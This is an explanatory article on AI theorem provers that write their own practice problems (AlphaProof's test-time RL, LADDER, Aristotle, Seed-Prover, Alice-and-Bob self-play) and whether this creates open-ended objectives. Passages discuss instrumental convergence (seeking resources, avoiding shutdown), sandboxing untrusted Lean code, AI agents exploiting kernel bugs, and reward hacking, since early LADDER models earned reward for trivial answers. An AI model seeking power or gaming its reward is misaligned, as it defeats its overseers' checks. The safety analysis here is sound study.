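# Self-generated problems and conjectures in mathematical AI, and whether they create open-ended objectives

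## How a prover learns from a proof checker, and what open-ended means

Automated theorem proving uses computers to find proofs of mathematical statements. In much current work, the prover, the program that looks for the proof, is a language model. It writes its proofs in a formal language so that a second, far simpler program can check every step. For a long time, people supplied all the statements. Some provers now also train on statements written by an AI model. These are either easier versions of a theorem the prover can't yet prove or new conjectures that no one requested.

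People usually build systems that generate their own problems because a prover stops improving when it runs out of problems of the right difficulty, and a model can write new ones faster than people can. The practice also matters for AI safety. A system that chooses its own theorems has no obvious place to stop, unlike a prover that is given one theorem and finishes when it has a proof. An aim that can never be completed might give a system reason to acquire computing power, money or influence. Whether it would depends on exactly what the system is rewarded for and what it is able to do.

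### Statements, proofs and the checker

A formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). This takes so many steps that software does the checking. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular language for formal proofs among mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and a new proof can cite any of them.

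The following small theorem is adapted from Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of an introductory textbook:

```
example (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two propositions, p and q, and an assumption, named h, that both hold (∧ means "and"). The claim that q and p hold comes after the last colon in the statement. The second line is the proof. `And.right h` extracts a proof of q from h, `And.left h` extracts a proof of p, and `And.intro` joins them in that order into a proof of "q and p".

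Lean treats a proposition as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as a piece of data of that type. To check the proof, Lean works out the type of the expression on the second line and compares it with the claim. Here they match. If the two halves were swapped, the expression would have the type "p and q", which is not the claim, so Lean would reject it. Proofs of deep theorems can run to millions of lines, but Lean checks them in the same way.

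Most people don't write such expressions by hand. They use tactics, small programs that each advance the proof by a step and build the expression in the background. The kernel is the part of Lean that only checks expressions, so a faulty tactic may build a bad expression but cannot make the kernel accept it.

An accepted proof establishes that the statement follows from Lean's axioms and from the definitions in the statement, provided the kernel is correct. In July 2026 a programming error led the kernel to accept an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Lean's developers fixed the error within days, as de Moura recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and anyone who wants more assurance than the official one gives can recheck a proof with all of them. One of them,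 con-leche, has a computer-checked proof of its own consistency, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Its creator, Breitner, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug like the one in July unless someone had asked it to.

No kernel can establish that a formal statement is the one people had in mind, a limit that the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that, for n of 3 or more, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A natural-looking Lean version ranges over Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. Real projects have a related gap.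 Of about 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

For an important result, people check the statement separately from the proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, and the volunteers who certified it checked both the statement and the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they isolated Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted, and used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof.

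Acceptance by the checker also doesn't show that an accompanying argument in ordinary language is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. The formal theorem can therefore be proved even if the written proof is wrong.

The checker also does not measure a theorem's value. It would give the same verdict to a correct proof of the two-line theorem above as to a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This matters little when people choose the statements, because they have already decided what is worth proving, but it matters much more when a model chooses them.

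### Training on a fixed list of problems

A proof checker's verdict makes a good training signal because it takes little compute and is hard to game. The simplest way to use it is expert iteration. The prover starts with a list of formal statements and writes several attempted proofs of each. It then trains on the attempts the checker accepts, which makes similar proofs more likely in the next round, and the process repeats. Because problems overlap, a technique that worked on one theorem becomes more frequent in the prover's attempts at others, and the prover can eventually prove some theorems that it failed to prove in the first round.

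Reinforcement learning (RL) puts the same idea in terms of reward. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the prover writes proof y when it receives statement x, and let v(y) be 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 if it does not. The average of v over many attempts is the prover's pass rate on x. A basic RL method called REINFORCE changes the prover's parameters in the direction

average over attempts of v(y) · ∇ log π(y | x),

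where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in parameters that most increases the probability of y. Each accepted proof pushes the parameters towards producing it again. Each rejected proof contributes nothing, since its v is 0. With a pass-or-fail reward, this comes very close to expert iteration.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares expert iteration with REINFORCE, using a prover with 7 billion parameters and a fixed list of 3,323 problems, from school to undergraduate level. The prover attempted each problem eight times per round. The paper's version of expert iteration stopped sampling a problem once the prover had solved it 16 times. Its version of REINFORCE learned only from problems the prover solved in at most half of its attempts, so that easy problems did not dominate. REINFORCE solved the most problems, with expert iteration close behind. A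 third method, which scores each attempt against others at the same problem, did worst because the prover's attempts lost their variety, and extra attempts add little when the proofs are nearly the same.

In that experiment the prover wrote each proof all at once, but other provers work step by step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, AlphaProof from Google DeepMind. At each step the prover receives what it may assume and what remains to be proved, and it responds with one tactic. An episode begins with a statement and ends when the prover finds a proof or runs out of time. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher.

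### Why learning stalls

The prover learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. If it makes eight attempts and none succeeds, every v in the REINFORCE formula is 0, so the whole expression is 0. An attempt that was one step short of a proof gets the same 0 as gibberish. The prover has used computing time, but its parameters haven't changed. Expert iteration has the same problem, because it has no accepted proof to train on.

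This is the sparse-reward problem, and overcoming it with more attempts takes a lot of compute. If the pass rate is p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which for very small p is roughly k times p. If a proof needs two unrelated lemmas, and the prover finds each of them in one attempt out of a thousand, it will find both in about one attempt out of a million. At eight attempts per round, the average wait for the first reward is 125,000 rounds.

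Now suppose somebody adds the two lemmas to the list as separate problems. The first success on either should come after about 125 rounds, and from then on the prover has something to learn from. Once it finds each lemma in half of its attempts, it will prove the original theorem in about a quarter of them. The prover improves because the lemmas are easy enough for it to earn some reward, while the theorem and the checker stay the same.

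The prover also learns little from theorems it always proves, even though they can still earn reward. Over a long run, a fixed list therefore splits into problems the prover has mastered and problems it never solves, with fewer and fewer in between. Bailey and colleagues modelled the share of their list that a prover had solved as an S-shaped curve that rises towards a ceiling as the number of attempts grows. For their best RL method, the fitted ceiling was below 100%, so if that projection is right, the prover would not have solved the whole list even with unlimited further computing.

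People could write the missing intermediate problems, but they would have to know which lemmas the prover lacks at a given moment, and they may not know what lemmas an unproved theorem needs. A model can write the problems instead. To prove a single hard theorem, AlphaProof trains on model-written variants of it. Bailey and colleagues train a second model, a conjecturer, to write problems at the limit of what the prover can do.

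A prover can learn from a generated problem even if it misstates the original. Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and they kept the mistranslations because the prover could still try to prove or disprove them. The misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem would make a good exercise because a = b = c = 0 disproves it.

### Instrumental convergence and the argument from a fixed checker

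Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2012. For example, a hospital and a gambler can both use money, and neither can pursue its goals if it ceases to exist. According to the thesis, an agent that plans well and whose success depends on the state of the world would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, even if its designers never mentioned either. The agent need not want power for its own sake, because its other goals would give it a reason to seek power.

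A prover with a given statement and a pass-or-fail checker looks like an exception. Whether a text proves the statement depends only on the text and the statement, so a prover with more money or influence would get the same verdict for the same proof.

The prover's situation is just as narrow. In the setup Hubert and colleagues describe, it observes only assumptions and goals, and it acts only by writing tactics. However, Lean files can contain code that acts on the computer that builds them, so a careful version of the argument also assumes the precautions that the Lean Language Reference recommends for untrusted proofs. Those precautions are to build the file in a sealed-off environment, export the proof, and check the exported copy where the file's code cannot reach it.

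A prover can finish its work on a given statement, because a pass is the best possible result and a second pass adds nothing. Even where shorter proofs score higher, as with AlphaProof, there is a shortest proof, and it earns the maximum score. Once the prover has the maximum score, more resources can't raise it.

Computing time is the hardest case for the argument, because a longer search finds more proofs. But the prover does not control how long it searches. In AlphaProof's training, a separate program sets the search budget for each attempt, and no proof step can increase it. Training would also not accidentally teach the prover to acquire resources, because RL makes rewarded outputs more likely, and the only outputs rewarded in this prover's training were parts of proofs.

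If all this holds, instrumental convergence could be true of agents in general without giving such a prover a reason to seek anything outside the formal system. Objections to the argument concern systems that don't meet all of its conditions, and a system that writes its own problems might be one of them. People often call such a system open-ended, a term with several meanings.

### Four meanings of "open-ended"

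A system can have any one of the following four properties without the other three:

- No fixed list of problems: the system works on statements that nobody had written down when training began.
- A moving reward: what an output earns depends on the learner's current ability, so a problem that earns reward this week may earn none next week.
- No top score: no attainable result is the best one, so there is always more to do. An objective with this property is an open-ended objective.
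- Free choice of means: the system can take whatever actions would help, such as running programs, renting computers or writing to people, instead of only producing proof steps.

The table applies them to four simple cases.

| System | No fixed list | Moving reward | No top score | Free choice of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration on a fixed set of theorems | No | No | No | No |
| A conjecturer and a prover that practise at the edge of the prover's ability and stop when they have proved one target theorem | Yes | Yes | No | No |
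| A prover whose score is the number of different theorems it has proved | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An agent that has to prove one theorem and has internet access and a budget | No | No | No | Yes |

A reward that changes as a system improves can keep the system busy indefinitely and still have a maximum. Bailey and colleagues reward their conjecturer partly for difficulty. A problem that the prover solves at least once in eight attempts can earn one minus its pass rate, provided it is not among the easiest of its round. As the prover improves, the same problem earns less, so the conjecturer has to find harder ones. However strong the prover becomes, this part of the reward can never exceed 7/8 for any single problem.

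An objective can also have no highest achievable score even when the total reward is bounded. If a system earned half a point for its first new theorem, a quarter for its second, an eighth for its third and so on, every new theorem would raise its total, but the total would always stay below one.

The argument from a fixed checker depends on two premises, that there is a top score and that the prover cannot freely choose its means. It does not depend on who writes the practice problems or how their difficulty changes during training.

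### Open-endedness as novelty and learnability

The best-known formal definition in machine learning concerns something else again. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be aircraft designs, game strategies or theorems. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t tries to predict the one that will appear at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

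- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that an observer who stopped learning today would keep encountering artifacts that are harder to predict than the earlier ones. Learnability means that seeing more of the past artifacts always makes the next one easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues illustrate both with a television that shows random noise. Once an observer has learned the statistics of the noise, nothing more surprises them, so the television lacks novelty. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, the observer keeps being surprised, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so it lacks learnability. A program that printed 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on forever would lack novelty, although every line would be a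 new theorem.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. It kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training before it began to level off, so it was open-ended over a month but probably not over a year.

Of the four properties above, the definition is closest to the absence of a fixed list, applied to what a system produces. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be endlessly novel, because an observer who can model the data will eventually have nothing left to learn from it. They also suggest adapting task difficulty to the learner's ability, which is close to a moving reward, but they present this as a way to build an open-ended system, not as part of the definition.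 In the definition itself, they do not mention reward or restrict what actions a system may take.

So a system can be open-ended in their sense without having an open-ended objective. Their first example is AlphaGo, a Go program whose strategies kept surprising human experts who had studied its earlier ones. But AlphaGo could only play Go, where no result is better than a win. An open-ended objective also doesn't make a system open-ended. If the program that prints sums is scored by the number of lines it prints, it has no maximum score, but its output soon bores any observer.

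The definition accounts for usefulness only through the observer, whose measure of error determines which features of an artifact count. Hughes and colleagues regard steering an open-ended system as a separate, unsolved problem. They give mathematics as one example, warning that the domain is so broad that such a system may end up pursuing obscure theorems.

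## Test-time reinforcement learning on variants of one theorem

A system that writes its own problems may drift toward obscure theorems, and one way to prevent this is to tie every problem to a theorem that people already want proved. AlphaProof does this for its hardest targets. After its general training, it trains again on hundreds of thousands of variants of a single target problem. This is called test-time reinforcement learning. The same name is also used for a method that has no proof checker and rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers.

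### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters. At each step it outputs several tactics and an estimate of how many more steps the proof needs. A search program uses both to build a tree whose nodes are proof states and whose branches are tactics. The program repeatedly picks a promising node, runs the network's tactics in Lean, discards those that fail and adds the rest to the tree.

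The estimate reflects the reward of −1 per tactic. Let m be the estimated number of steps to a finished proof, counting the tactic under consideration. The search values that tactic at

0.99^(m − 1),

so a tactic that should finish the proof at once is worth 1, and one that begins a 50-step route is worth about 0.61. The search adds a bonus for tactics that the network rates as likely and that it has rarely tried, which stops it from committing to one route too early.

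Some tactics split a goal into parts. To prove "p and q", for example, the prover has to prove p and q separately. Hubert and colleagues score a split by its longest part, not by the total steps. Parts that need 3 and 10 steps count as 10, while parts that need 6 and 7 count as 7. This rewards the prover for splitting a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof discards failed attempts and trains its network only on proofs that Lean accepts. It trains the network to suggest the tactic used in each state of those proofs and corrects its estimates of the number of steps left. This is close to expert iteration, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes AlphaProof as an extension of earlier work that applied expert iteration to Lean.

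### Eighty million problems and a rule for choosing among them

The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 human-written proof steps from Mathlib. After that it needed problems to practise on, because mathematics, unlike Go with its empty board, has no single starting position that leads to all the others.

Gemini, Google's language model, translated a million existing problems into about 80 million Lean statements for practice. It wrote several versions of each problem and went back over the collection as it improved. Before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, its first attempt at translation was correct for 60% of a sample of 50 past IMO problems. Writing the statements took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day),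 compared with about 80,000 for learning to prove them.

A scheduling program called the matchmaker assigns statements to the prover, half the time to prove and half the time to disprove. It favours problems that Hubert and colleagues call "interesting", meaning that the prover has attempted them only a few times, or has solved them in some recent attempts and failed in others. According to the settings in their supplement, an interesting problem has a weight of 1 in the matchmaker's choice. The weight falls to 0.1 if the prover hasn't solved the problem after eight attempts, to 0.001 after twelve proofs in a row, and to 0 after a disproof.

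The rule steers practice towards problems with a pass rate between 0 and 1. As the prover improves, a statement can go from unsolved to interesting to mastered, so the curriculum changes without anyone rewriting it. "Interesting" here means only that a problem is currently useful practice, not that it meets a standard of mathematical taste, which Hubert and colleagues leave as an open question.

The matchmaker also limits the length of each search. The limit starts at 250 simulations (passes through the search tree) and rises by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000.

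### Writing variants of the target

Training on one theorem has an advantage over searching for longer, as Rute (2024) explained in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a discussion among Lean users. Without training, a prover that works out how to handle a certain kind of subgoal in one search has to work it out again in the next, and even in another branch of the same tree if the subgoal there is slightly different. Training stores the discovery in the network, so the prover can use it in every later search. But training can't start until the prover has solved something, and variants give it problems it can solve.

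AlphaProof prepares and uses them as follows:

1. Gemini receives the target in Lean, with examples from a collection of 791 problems that each come with a variant. The examples illustrate familiar ways to approach a hard problem, such as simplifying it, generalizing it, proposing a lemma or looking for an analogy. Gemini then writes variants of the target, sometimes as a linked set that breaks the problem into steps.
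2. A program makes more variants by systematically changing the target's assumptions or conclusion.
3. Lean rejects any variant that is not a well-formed statement. False variants stay in, just as mistranslated problems do in the general training.
4. Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the target's, go back to Gemini as starting points for more. This continues for up to 15 rounds.
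5. After the removal of duplicates, hundreds of thousands of variants remain. A copy of the general network trains on them and on the target itself.

The matchmaker also runs this training, but it responds faster to failure, starting each problem at 125 simulations and doubling the budget after a failure. A quarter of the training data still comes from Mathlib and the general model's own proofs, presumably so that the copy keeps its earlier abilities. When the copy proves the target, the matchmaker stops assigning the target and its variants.

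A proved variant affects the attempt on the target theorem only through the network's parameters. AlphaProof does not supply the variant as a lemma, so the final proof must be complete without citing it.

### What a variant can teach

Problem 1 of the 2024 IMO is a good example because its solution is short. Write ⌊x⌋ for x rounded down to a whole number, and let

S(n) = ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋.

The problem, reproduced in the online archive Skoljka, is to find all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n. The answer is the even integers. AlphaProof needed a candidate answer before it could attempt a proof, so Gemini proposed 500. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong ones with short searches.

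According to Rute, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind said in an interview that some variants restricted a problem to even numbers, some to rational numbers and some to numbers below a bound. The table applies these restrictions to Problem 1 and adds a lemma. Its statements are illustrations, not output from AlphaProof.

| Variant | What its proof could teach |
|---|---|
| If α is an even integer, S(n) is always a multiple of n. | Rounding has no effect on whole numbers, so S(n) = (α/2) · n(n + 1). This is half of the theorem. |
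| If α = 1/q for a whole number q ≥ 2, the property fails for some n. | Take n = q. Every term before the last is 0 and the last is 1, so S(n) = 1, which is not a multiple of n. |
| If 0 < α < 1, the property fails for some n. | The same idea works without fractions. Take the first n for which nα is at least 1, and again S(n) = 1. |
| The property holds for α exactly when it holds for α + 2. | Adding 2 to α adds n(n + 1) to S(n), which is a multiple of n. It is therefore enough to study α between −1 and 1. |

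Two cases remain. For α = 1, the property fails at n = 2 because S(2) = 3. For α between −1 and 0, if n is the first positive integer for which nα is below −1, then S(n) = −(n + 1), which is not a multiple of n because n is at least 2.

The variant about 1/q is useful because it makes the right n almost explicit, so a prover could find the idea there and then reuse it when α is any real number between 0 and 1. The full proof does not need this variant.

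### Results by computing budget

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems in Lean. MiniF2F contains school competition problems. Formal-imo contains 258 past IMO problems from every area except geometry. PutnamBench contains problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, and they used 189 of these as the test set.

| Method and average budget per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | PutnamBench |
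|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The gains depended heavily on the subject. From the smallest to the largest budget, the solve rate for IMO number theory rose from 38.6% to 75.7%. For combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, it rose only from 11.2% to 20.3%.

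Some of the improvement in the last two rows would probably have come from extra computing alone. Fifty TPU days is 100 times as much as 12 TPU hours. From 2 TPU minutes to 12 TPU hours, plain search gained about 4 percentage points on formal-imo for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, it would have reached about 52% with 50 TPU days and 56% with 500, roughly two points below test-time RL in each case. On PutnamBench, the same calculation puts test-time RL three points behind plain search at 50 TPU days and three points ahead at 500. Search may well level off before then, and Hubert and colleagues argue that test-time RL often solves problems that more search cannot. However, the largest search-only budget they report is 12 TPU hours, so their figures don't separate the effect of the variants from that of the extra computing.

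In these tests, they also trained on variants of many target problems at once, so the variants of one problem could help solve others too.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof worked on five problems that experts had translated into Lean by hand. It proved Problems 1, 2 and 6, each after two to three days of test-time RL, but did not solve either of the combinatorics problems. Only five contestants solved Problem 6. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

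Provers have improved much since 2024. In July 2025, *Seed-Prover* (2025) reported that ByteDance's prover of the same name had proved 78.1% of the past IMO problems in a similar collection and more than half of PutnamBench. At that month's IMO, ByteDance and Harmonic, which makes the prover Aristotle, each solved five of the six problems, proving four in Lean and using a separate program outside Lean for the geometry problem. Language models writing in ordinary language also solved five. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* cautioned at the time that all five were easier than the hardest problem AlphaProof had solved, so the contest could not show whether language models had caught up.

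AI systems have since moved beyond contest problems. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that the company's M3 language model passed the gold-medal threshold on both the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It adds that smaller models now show strong contest ability and that GPT 5.5 has solved long-standing open problems. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), subtitled "Mastering Undergraduate-Level Theorem Proving", describes a successor to Seed-Prover that writes a proof one lemma at a time.

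Some recent provers don't retrain for each problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* lists Kimina-Prover as another system with test-time RL, but also lists newer systems such as Numina-Lean-Agent, which connects Claude Code, a general coding agent, to Lean.

### When an "easier" variant is harder

Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, applied the idea of training on variants to integrals, with small models and no formal proofs. In their method, a model writes simpler versions of an integral, then simpler versions of those, down to three levels. They give this example of one path, from the original function to the simplest:

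(x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) → x²/(x⁴ + 1) → 1/(x² + 1) → 1/x²

The last function is a textbook exercise whose integral is −1/x. The one before it has a standard integral, arctan x. But x²/(x⁴ + 1) is the hardest problem on the path, although it was supposed to be the first step down from the original. The original's denominator equals (x² + 1)², so the fraction reduces to 1/(x² + 1), the third function in the path. x²/(x⁴ + 1) doesn't simplify this way, and integrating it means factoring x⁴ + 1 into two quadratics that contain √2. A model that learned only the third integral would be one cancellation away from solving the original.

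Simonds and Yoshiyama found that this happened often. In one experiment, about 8% of the variants were effectively unsolvable, meaning that a computer algebra program needed more than five seconds to solve them, and many more were harder than the integrals they came from. The model also repeated itself when simply asked for easier versions. To get more variety, Simonds and Yoshiyama suggested three to five random changes each time, requested ten variants at once and told the model to think like particular mathematicians, such as Euler or Gauss. Variants that were too hard earned no reward, so they did little harm beyond wasting computation. AlphaProof can tolerate poor variants for much the same reason, because its matchmaker gives less weight to problems that the prover keeps failing to solve.

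LADDER checks a proposed answer numerically, testing whether it agrees with the original integral to within 1% over short intervals around five random points. This check is easier to exploit than Lean. Early models earned reward for trivial answers, such as the integration symbol itself, until Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject them.

Training on variants of a set of practice integrals raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on undergraduate problems from 1% to 82%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 73% on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee. When Simonds and Yoshiyama also trained it on variants of each exam question, its score rose to 90%, which they checked against the official solutions. They restored the model's original parameters after every question, so nothing it learned from one question could help with the next. This is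 therefore more direct evidence than AlphaProof's that training on variants of a problem helps a model solve that problem, although the extra training used extra computing in both cases.

### Lemmas that the prover can cite

A model can learn a useful habit from a variant that may never appear in the final proof. Aristotle and Seed-Prover instead concentrate on statements that can be part of that proof.

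According to *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic's system first uses a language model to write a proof in ordinary language, break it into short lemmas, and translate their statements into Lean. A search program attempts the lemmas before the main theorem. If the theorem is still unproved, the language model revises the list based on which lemmas were proved. It may break a difficult step into smaller ones or abandon the whole strategy.

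For the hardest problems, Aristotle also attempts the theorem and its lemmas, and if the theorem remains unproved, it retrains on records of those searches and tries again. A failed attempt at the theorem can still be useful, because Aristotle's general training treats a subgoal proved along the way as if it had been the original problem, and subgoals it failed to prove after a long effort help to train its estimates of what is provable. Harmonic's team found that retraining solved some difficult problems that the original model had failed to solve with the same amount of search. AlphaProof's results lack this kind of comparison, but Harmonic's team gives no solve rates for it, and the retraining required additional computing.

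Seed-Prover does not retrain for each problem. For its hardest targets, it begins by writing about 5,000 conjectures about the objects in the problem, without first choosing a proof strategy. If the problem concerns an unknown function, for example, it might conjecture that the function is periodic or that it never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each conjecture, adds the proved ones to a pool of lemmas, and uses those lemmas to write more conjectures.

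After days of work, the pool holds several thousand lemmas. Seed-Prover scores them by how often it managed to prove them, their relevance as rated by another language model, and the length of their proofs. It favours lemmas it rarely managed to prove, because ByteDance's team found that these were often crucial to the final proof. Several hundred of the best lemmas go to the prover, which tries the target again. Seed-Prover proved Problems 3 and 4 of the 2025 IMO this way.

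Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, which concerns functions that satisfy an unusual equation, shows how much the results of these approaches can differ. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blog post about the system's solutions, people usually start by proving general facts about the function, such as that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof's proof works through a long series of cases and seems to establish no such facts. Seed-Prover's conjectures are meant to capture these general facts, and a person reading the proof could learn something from them.

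| System | Extra problems | How they help with the target |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Variants from a prompted language model and a program | Training on their proofs |
| LADDER, at test time | A tree of integrals meant to be simpler | Training on their solutions, followed by a reset |
| Aristotle | Lemmas from a draft proof | Citing them and training on the searches |
| Seed-Prover | Conjectures about the objects in the problem | Citing the proved ones |

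### What the variant generator is rewarded for, and when the work ends

AlphaProof's test-time training changes only the prover. Gemini, which writes the variants, receives no reward even when the prover learns from one. Bailey and colleagues, by contrast, train a conjecturer whose reward depends on how the prover does. Without a reward, training can't push Gemini towards statements that score well and teach the prover nothing, but it also can't teach Gemini which variants help. The matchmaker makes up for this by having the prover try a very large number of variants, which is partly why test-time RL takes so much compute.

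LADDER writes all its variants before RL begins, so training results cannot influence them. The prover's results do affect Aristotle's lemmas, but through a new prompt to the language model. Seed-Prover is less clear. ByteDance's team trained it to propose conjectures, but the reward they describe is for proofs. It is 1 for a proved statement and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for failing to write lemmas first.

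The target also determines when AlphaProof stops. Once AlphaProof has proved the target, it abandons any undecided variants, even a generalization that mathematicians might value more. It doesn't look for a shorter proof either, although one would score higher. If it finds no proof, it stops when it has used up the computing budget that people set. *Seed-Prover 1.5* gives the same two stopping points for its prover, a verified proof of the known goal or an exhausted budget.

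Test-time RL therefore removes the fixed list of problems without creating an open-ended objective. The number of variants could grow indefinitely, but proving more of them serves no purpose once the target theorem is proved. The prover acts only by writing tactics, so both premises of the argument from a fixed checker still hold.

In Seed-Prover, the target also keeps the extra problems relevant. Proved conjectures lead to new conjectures, and this cycle would not end by itself. Seed-Prover discards lemmas unrelated to the target and eventually returns to the target with the best of the rest. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a stricter rule. Every new lemma must come with a list of the theorems or lemmas it is meant to help prove, and the prover can use it only for those. Neither rule would work without a target, because there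 would be no theorem for the lemmas to help prove.

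## Training a model to pose problems at the edge of a prover's ability

AlphaProof's test-time training trains only the prover, whereas asymmetric self-play also trains the model that poses the tasks. That model is rewarded for tasks that are hard but still possible for a second model, the solver, so it has to pose harder tasks as the solver improves.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) calls the roles of the conjecturer and the prover "asymmetric but cooperative". The two have different jobs, whereas in ordinary self-play, such as a Go program playing against itself, both players do the same job and one of them loses.

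### Alice and Bob

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained two versions of one agent, named Alice and Bob, in simple simulated worlds. Alice acts for a while and then stops. In one form of the game, the world then resets and Bob has to reach the state Alice reached. In the other, Bob starts where Alice stopped and has to undo what she did.

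Let t_A be the number of steps Alice takes and t_B the number Bob takes. With a scaling constant γ, their rewards are:

- Bob: −γ · t_B
- Alice: γ · max(0, t_B − t_A)

If Bob fails, t_B is set to the time left in the episode after Alice's turn. Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps and Alice uses 5 of them. If Bob also needs 5, Alice earns nothing. If he needs 20, she earns 15γ, and if he fails, she earns 70γ. But if Alice spends 30 steps on a task that Bob fails, she earns only 20γ. Her best choice is therefore the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do, which is also a sensible next lesson for him.

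In a maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door, Alice at first changed nothing, then set tasks that involved one object, then two, then three. The real task was to reach a flag on the far side of the door. After this practice, Bob learned it much faster than an agent that trained on the real task alone, and faster than he did when Alice acted at random.

Alice can safely earn reward when Bob fails, at least in the version with a reset, because she has shown that the task is possible. A conjecturer that only writes down a statement hasn't shown that it can be proved. The prover may fail because the statement is false, so a conjecturer rewarded for such failures could simply write false statements. The conjecturers described below therefore get no credit for a statement that goes unproved.

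Alice's reward also doesn't encourage variety. Sukhbaatar and colleagues point out that it favours the single hardest task for Bob over a range of hard tasks. In a swimming simulation, Alice mostly taught Bob to move in one direction.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a finite, predictable world with resets, once neither agent can improve while the other stays the same, Bob can take the fastest route between any two states and Alice earns no reward. Mathematics has infinitely many statements, so a conjecturer need not run out of tasks in this way.

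### From games to theorems

Theorem proving has exact rules, as Go does, but it is not a two-player game by default. In *Designing Game of Theorems*, Nagashima (2019) considered how to turn it into one. He expected progress to stall on hard problems if the contest simply gave two provers the same list of known theorems and kept the one that proved more. His example added Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to a list of 100 known theorems. A prover might learn to prove all 100 theorems and still be so far from proving the conjecture that no small improvement would change its score.

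Nagashima proposed that two versions of a prover search for a proof of the hard target. Each would then try to prove the subgoals that the other had proved on the way. A subgoal would be worth more points if the search that produced it had rated it as important to the target. The winner would be varied slightly and play again, until some version proved the target. He published the design without experiments. Like Alice's tasks, his subgoals are certain to be solvable, since another prover has already solved them.

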